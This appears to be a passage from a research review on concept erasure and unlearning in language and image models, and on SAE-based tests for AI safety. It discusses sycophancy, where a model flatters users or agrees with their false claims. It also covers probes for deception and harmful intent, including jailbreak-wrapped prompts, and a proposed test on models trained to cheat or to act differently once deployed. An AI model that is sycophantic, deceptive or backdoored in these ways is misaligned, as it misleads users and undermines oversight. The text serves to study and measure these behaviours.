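Editing the embeddings helped every method. But even with the embeddings intact, the model regained only nine points after SNMF, far less than after RMU or CRISP. Part of the difference in durability therefore comes from how a method changes the weights, since RMU and CRISP train the model further while SNMF and PISCES edit the weights directly.

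#### What this implies about words and concepts

In the biography experiments, a method risked removing the words but leaving the concept. EMBER's results show that a method can also do the opposite, changing how the later layers process a concept but leaving knowledge in the word embeddings. The embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" share a direction before the model processes any context, and retraining can probably use that link to rebuild the rest of the knowledge, so a thorough removal has to change the embeddings too.

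Llama doesn't rely only on the embeddings of these tokens to answer the questions. One baseline replaced them with the average embedding, which amounts to deleting those words from the input. Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions, compared with 45.8% after EMBER alone. It could apparently work out many answers from the rest of the question and the options.

EMBER may do better than this deletion because it reverses the concept's contribution instead of only removing it. Setting δ = 1 would subtract exactly that contribution, but the effect kept growing until δ was about 50, where the embedding contains 49 times the original contribution with the opposite sign. This could give the later layers wrong information, whereas an average embedding gives them none. The size of the edit doesn't fully explain the effect, because random noise scaled to EMBER's edits left accuracy at 76.9%.

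The researchers also tested the edited words in unrelated contexts, much like the "word without concept" cell of the crossed design. After they erased Harry Potter from Gemma with SNMF and EMBER, the model requested more context when asked who the main character in *Harry Potter* is, but it could still describe Prince Harry. The edit had therefore not simply disabled the word "Harry". Other edits did more damage to unrelated answers. After the erasure of Valentine's Day, Llama fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. CRISP caused similar damage without changing the embeddings. After it erased gambling, Llama gave a confused answer about the blackjack oak, a tree.

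The main remaining gap is the lack of questions that refer to the concept without using the edited words. Questions such as "What is Harry Potter's middle name?" name the concept outright. EMBER edits only English tokens, and the researchers expect the knowledge to remain accessible in other languages. Questions in Chinese, or about "the boy wizard with the scar", would test whether the removal extends beyond the edited words.

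### Unlearning as a score for SAEs

SAEBench includes a simpler test of the same kind. Karvonen and colleagues select latents that activate much more often on specialised biology texts than on ordinary Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. With a good SAE, this lowers the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, but not on MMLU.

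Gemma-2-2B scored high enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets to show whether knowledge had been removed. If a model scores 28% on questions with four options, even a perfect removal can lower its accuracy by only three points, to the 25% expected from guessing. Larger models have this problem too. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B began at 71.2% on biology but only 45.3% on computer security, so its accuracy on the second test could fall less than half as far before reaching chance.

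The score is also weak evidence that knowledge was removed, because forcing latents to negative values is a less strict test than zeroing them. The test doesn't include open-ended questions or retraining either, so it mainly measures whether an SAE offers a convenient way to suppress answers.

### Image generators

For image generators, the readout is a picture, and a second model judges whether the concept is in it. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench, which has more than 100 concepts and checks four kinds of neighbour:

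- objects that look similar, such as cats and tigers
- artists with similar styles
- members of the same category, such as goldfish and koi
- things people often mention together, such as the sun and moon

Five erasure methods were applied to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table covers the group of similar-looking objects and shows how often the judge recognised the requested object in the pictures.

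| Method | Erased object by name | Synonyms and paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |

Every method removed the object less completely under other names, such as "kitten" for "cat", as we would expect from surface-level removal. Only UCE left neighbouring concepts largely intact, and it also erased the least.

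After Receler was used to erase an artist's style, the judge still recognised that style in 45.3% of pictures from paraphrased prompts, but the styles of similar artists in only 22.8%. An edit can therefore miss other descriptions of its target while also damaging things that merely resemble it.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests concept erasure with text prompts, numerical inputs that stand in for words, and starting points derived from existing images. The methods it tested did well on text prompts. With the other two forms of input, the erased concept reappeared more than 90% of the time when the tester had full access to the model. The concept was therefore still in the generator, and the edits had mainly kept text prompts from producing it.

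Fixed prompts can miss failures even when the input is text. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents propose tests, criticise them, run them and learn from the results. On ten erased concepts, 51.1% of the images from these tests still showed the concept, compared with 12.6% when GPT-5 wrote the prompts directly. For the style of Van Gogh, GPT-5's prompts revealed no failures, while 90% of the agents' images showed the style. Weak prompts can therefore produce a perfect score even when the model can still generate the concept. For dogs, however, two older sets of tests did better than the agents, with the concept appearing in 90% of their images compared with 60% of the agents'.

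These figures come from deliberate attempts to find failures, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see the concept. Xue and colleagues also measure the share of test strategies that succeed, which fell from 68% to 39% with stronger erasure and was 32.5% on a larger image generator. They count a strategy as successful if any of its ten images shows the concept, so a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of images would give a success rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% even if none did. The lower figures therefore need a control with images known not to contain the concept.

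Combining the measures into one number can hide these problems. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, note that erasing "garbage truck" can also suppress "tow truck", and propose a score that balances robustness against image quality. The score is the harmonic mean of 1 − a and 1/(1 + log(1 + FID)), where a is the share of attempts that bring the concept back and FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones. With an FID of 15, a perfectly robust erasure scores 0.42, and one that fails half the time scores 0.35. The gap is small because the image-quality term is only 0.27 in both cases and dominates the mean. FID is also an average over many images, so it could easily miss the loss of a single neighbour like the tow truck.

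## Tests on concepts that matter for AI safety

After the re-analysis of SHIFT, Hua complained more broadly that researchers study how well a method separates two concepts but think too little about which concepts are worth separating. The usual pairs are gender and profession, or a review's sentiment and its product category. For safety, Hua would rather separate doing what a person wants from doing what looks good to that person.

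Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by being correct or by repeating what the rater already believes. These answers differ whenever the rater is mistaken. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy, and most of the tests below concern it.

### Why no word list is enough

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort a model's answers by whether they agree with the user and whether they are correct. For the question "What is 18 − 12?", the four cases are:

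| User's claim | Model's answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

A training set with only the first and last rows would be ambiguous, because every correct answer would also please the user. The middle rows correspond to the female professors and male nurses in the biographies.

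The reply "Yes, that's right" fits both of the first two rows, so a list of words to look for in the reply can't distinguish them. A baseline that can is deleting the user's claim from the prompt, since a model can't defer to an opinion it isn't given. This baseline fails when the question itself assumes the claim, as in "Why is 18 − 12 equal to 5?". It also discards any correct information in the claim that the model lacks.

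Sycophancy is also harder to label than subtraction, which anyone can check. It does the most harm on questions that users can't check, and researchers may not know the answers to those either. A model that repeats a user's mistake may just not know the right answer, so Vennemeyer and colleagues use only questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion.

A test that identifies a concept by a particular answer can measure the answer's wording instead of the concept. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) counts "Yes" as the sycophantic answer on exam questions and "NTA" ("not the asshole") on posts by people asking whether they behaved badly. It then looks for the layer where ablating one latent most reduces these answers. On the exam questions, a latent that only makes "Yes" more likely could pass this test. Adding questions where "No" is the sycophantic answer would help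 detect such a latent.

### Three proposed tests

In 2025 Hua outlined three tests on which SHIFT should beat simpler methods, preferably by enough to justify training SAEs. The data and success criteria below add detail to Hua's proposals.

| Test | Data | Baselines | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a probe that detects deception | Honest and deceptive answers, with some kinds of deception held out | The original probe, word deletion | The probe catches more of the held-out deception with no more false alarms |
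| Remove sycophancy from a reward model | Questions where the user is right and questions where the user is wrong | Projecting out a direction, deleting the user's opinion, ablating random latents | The reward for agreeing with false claims falls, and correct answers still win when the user is right |
| Tell apart models that behave alike in training | Ordinary models, and models deliberately trained to cheat or to act differently once deployed | Linear probes, methods that compare two models' features | The method identifies the bad models from training behaviour alone and doesn't accuse the ordinary ones |

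Developers train chatbots using the scores a reward model gives to answers. Hua knew of nobody who had tried to make a reward model less sycophantic by ablating its SAE latents. However, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) had already used a related method, which trains a probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and penalises answers with a high probe score. Any SAE method should have to outperform this one.

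Hua thought that success on the deception test would conclusively prove that SHIFT and SAEs are useful. That seems too strong, since one success could again depend on a cue specific to the dataset.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE probes and ordinary linear probes detect whether a user wants help to cause harm. Using Gemma 2 9B, they trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources.

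The prompts' wording was deliberately misleading. Some harmful requests came inside a jailbreak, a text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had, which is the "word without the concept" case. The test set also included held-out expressions, because its jailbreaks and harmless tasks were absent from training.

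An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fit it well but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They also report that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. These studies didn't run SHIFT, but it could hardly improve on a linear probe that already scores 0.999, so Hua's first test needs a setting where ordinary probes fail.

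A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. Some of the useful information was therefore in the error term, and ablating latents would not remove it.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that simple methods can find similar flaws without SAEs.

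### Separating sycophantic from genuine agreement

If a model represented sycophantic and genuine agreement as a single feature, no edit to that feature could stop the first without also stopping the second. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-30B represents the two separately, using arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts. For each kind of agreement, they computed the difference between the average activation on examples of that kind and the average on all other examples.

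In layers 2 to 10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the directions were nearly at right angles. By that layer, the model apparently represented agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one.

They then projected out all the directions they had found for sycophantic agreement, and the AUROC for detecting it fell to between 0.44 and 0.55. The scores came from the removed directions, so the AUROC had to fall whatever information remained. Only a new probe could measure that remaining information. The more informative result is that sycophantic agreement stayed detectable in later layers after they removed the directions for genuine agreement.

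The main steering experiment, which adds a direction instead of removing one, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a single general "agree" direction could have produced its results. Adding the sycophancy direction raised the model's acceptance of false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while other behaviours changed by about one point. But the model already accepted every true claim, so genuine agreement couldn't rise. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement made the model reject true claims, but it already accepted almost no false ones, so sycophancy could barely fall.

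A harder set of questions avoids most of this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of the answers agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. Steering along the direction for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour. If a single "agree" direction controlled both kinds of agreement, steering should have had a larger effect on agreement with misinformation, which was more common. This result is therefore better evidence that the two are separate.

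#### Ablating the parts that carry an opinion

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that pass on the user's opinion. Attention in each layer consists of several "heads", which copy different information between tokens. The researchers used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the prompt without the opinion, and measured how far the correct answer recovered.

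The opinion reached the last token from about layer 12, but the model selected its answer only from layer 17. Ablating a small set of the earlier heads removed most of the sycophancy but barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Chen and colleagues also varied how the user expressed the opinion:

| User's message | Heads shared with the original top ten | Correlation of the heads' effects |
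|---|---|---|
| Names the answer in a question without answer letters | 8 | 0.85 |
| Proposes another answer after the model has replied | 8 | 0.73 |
| Describes the answer without using its words | 8 | 0.86 |
| Asks only "Are you sure?" | 4 | 0.27 |

In the third row, the user might describe hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. The overlap shows that the heads do more than copy a word from the prompt, which makes this a much better test than the biographies. The next step would be to choose heads using opinions that name the answer, then check whether ablating them also stops the model from agreeing with opinions that only describe it. The last row suggests that the same ablation would leave another form of sycophancy largely intact.

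The experiment doesn't show whether the edited model would still listen to a user who is right. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion, so a model that ignored every user's opinion would get a perfect score. Deleting the opinion from the prompt would have the same result.

### Sycophancy in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, came close to Hua's second test, though they projected out directions instead of ablating latents. They used questions that each reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, then added a right or wrong suggestion. The table shows how often each model preferred the suggested answer:

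| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The ideal score is 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Projecting out a direction for agreement couldn't lower the first score without also lowering the second or causing other damage.

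Removing a reward model's preference for agreement need not harm its preference for correct answers. Suppose a reward model gave 2 points for a correct answer and 3 for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, the sycophantic answer would win 3 to 2. Removing the 3 points would fix this, and the correct answer would still win 2 to 0 when the user is right. But Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations, so the edit removes some of both. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem when INLP removed concepts that correlated with the target.

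Deleting the user's suggestion would again score a perfect 0% and 100% because of how the researchers chose the questions. A better test would include questions where the user has relevant knowledge that the reward model lacks.

Simpler biases were easier to remove. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy. Projecting out a length direction raised the rate for wordy correct answers to 76% and left the rate for concise ones almost unchanged.

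#### Removing formatting with SAE latents

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ablated SAE latents in reward models, but mainly to remove a preference for formatted text. It zeroed ten latents that were more active on text with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bold type. The average accuracy of six reward models rose by 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer did.

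One of the latents responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type, so the obvious baseline is to strip the Markdown from every answer before scoring it. Sun and colleagues instead compare SteerRM with a method that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain text from every activation. This method lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, but it is a weak baseline because it also changes the activations of answers with no formatting. The experiment shows that ablating latents can work in a reward model, but formatting is even easier to capture with a list of tokens than gender is.

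#### Training a chatbot on an edited reward

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made the most complete attempt so far in *BiasReducer*. They trained an SAE-like network with one latent for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They then edited the weights that turn a reward model's last activation into a score. For each attribute, they removed from these weights part of the direction in which the activations vary with its latent, much as LEACE uses covariance to choose what to remove.

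On three datasets of answers where style and quality can conflict, correcting one attribute per dataset raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, while using the latent's own direction raised it by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. The direction of a latent trained to detect an attribute can therefore work poorly for removing that attribute.

Liu and colleagues also trained two chatbots with the original and edited versions of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results:

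| Chatbot | Sycophancy before training | After training, original reward | After training, edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Judged quality was higher with the edited reward for Qwen and about the same for Llama. Few removal studies measure quality, which is the outcome that matters in practice. But sycophancy was already rare before the edit, and the edit could correct several attributes at once, so the results don't show that removing sycophancy caused Qwen's improvement. Comparing the edit with a random one of the same size and testing with users who are right would make the evidence much stronger.

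Tests also need to measure several biases after each edit because biases interact. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can lead a chatbot to exploit other biases, most likely sycophancy or expressed confidence. An edit could therefore pass a test for length and still make the chatbot worse.

### The case for keeping simple test beds

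If a method fails to remove sycophancy, the method may be poor, the labels may be wrong, or the model may have no separate representation of sycophancy. A simple test bed rules out some of these explanations. People rarely disagree about who is a nurse, so if a method can't remove gender from a nurse classifier, the method itself is probably at fault.

Smith and colleagues faced this problem when studying the concept of harmful intent. They suggested that the concept might not be a simple combination of a few others, that people might draw its boundary differently, or that their SAEs might have missed the relevant directions. They also suggested that the SAEs might represent accidental patterns as well as real ones. They guessed that several of these causes were at work and said it was hard to draw a clear conclusion. Disagreement about labels is also an uncertain explanation, since the linear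 probe did so well with the same labels.

Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly argue for artificial data, which lets them vary correctness and praise independently. They use it to find a mechanism, then check that mechanism on more natural conversations.

This is a good argument for using labels that are known to be correct, but it doesn't require concepts that a few words give away. Claims about arithmetic are a better first test than the biographies, because their labels are certain and the same reply can be honest or sycophantic depending on whether the claim is true. A researcher could fit a removal method on claims that users state outright, then test it on claims that their questions only assume, with equal numbers of true and false claims. Wrong labels couldn't explain a failure there, and a new probe could check whether the model represents the distinction. If the method succeeded,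 the next test would be questions with disputed answers.
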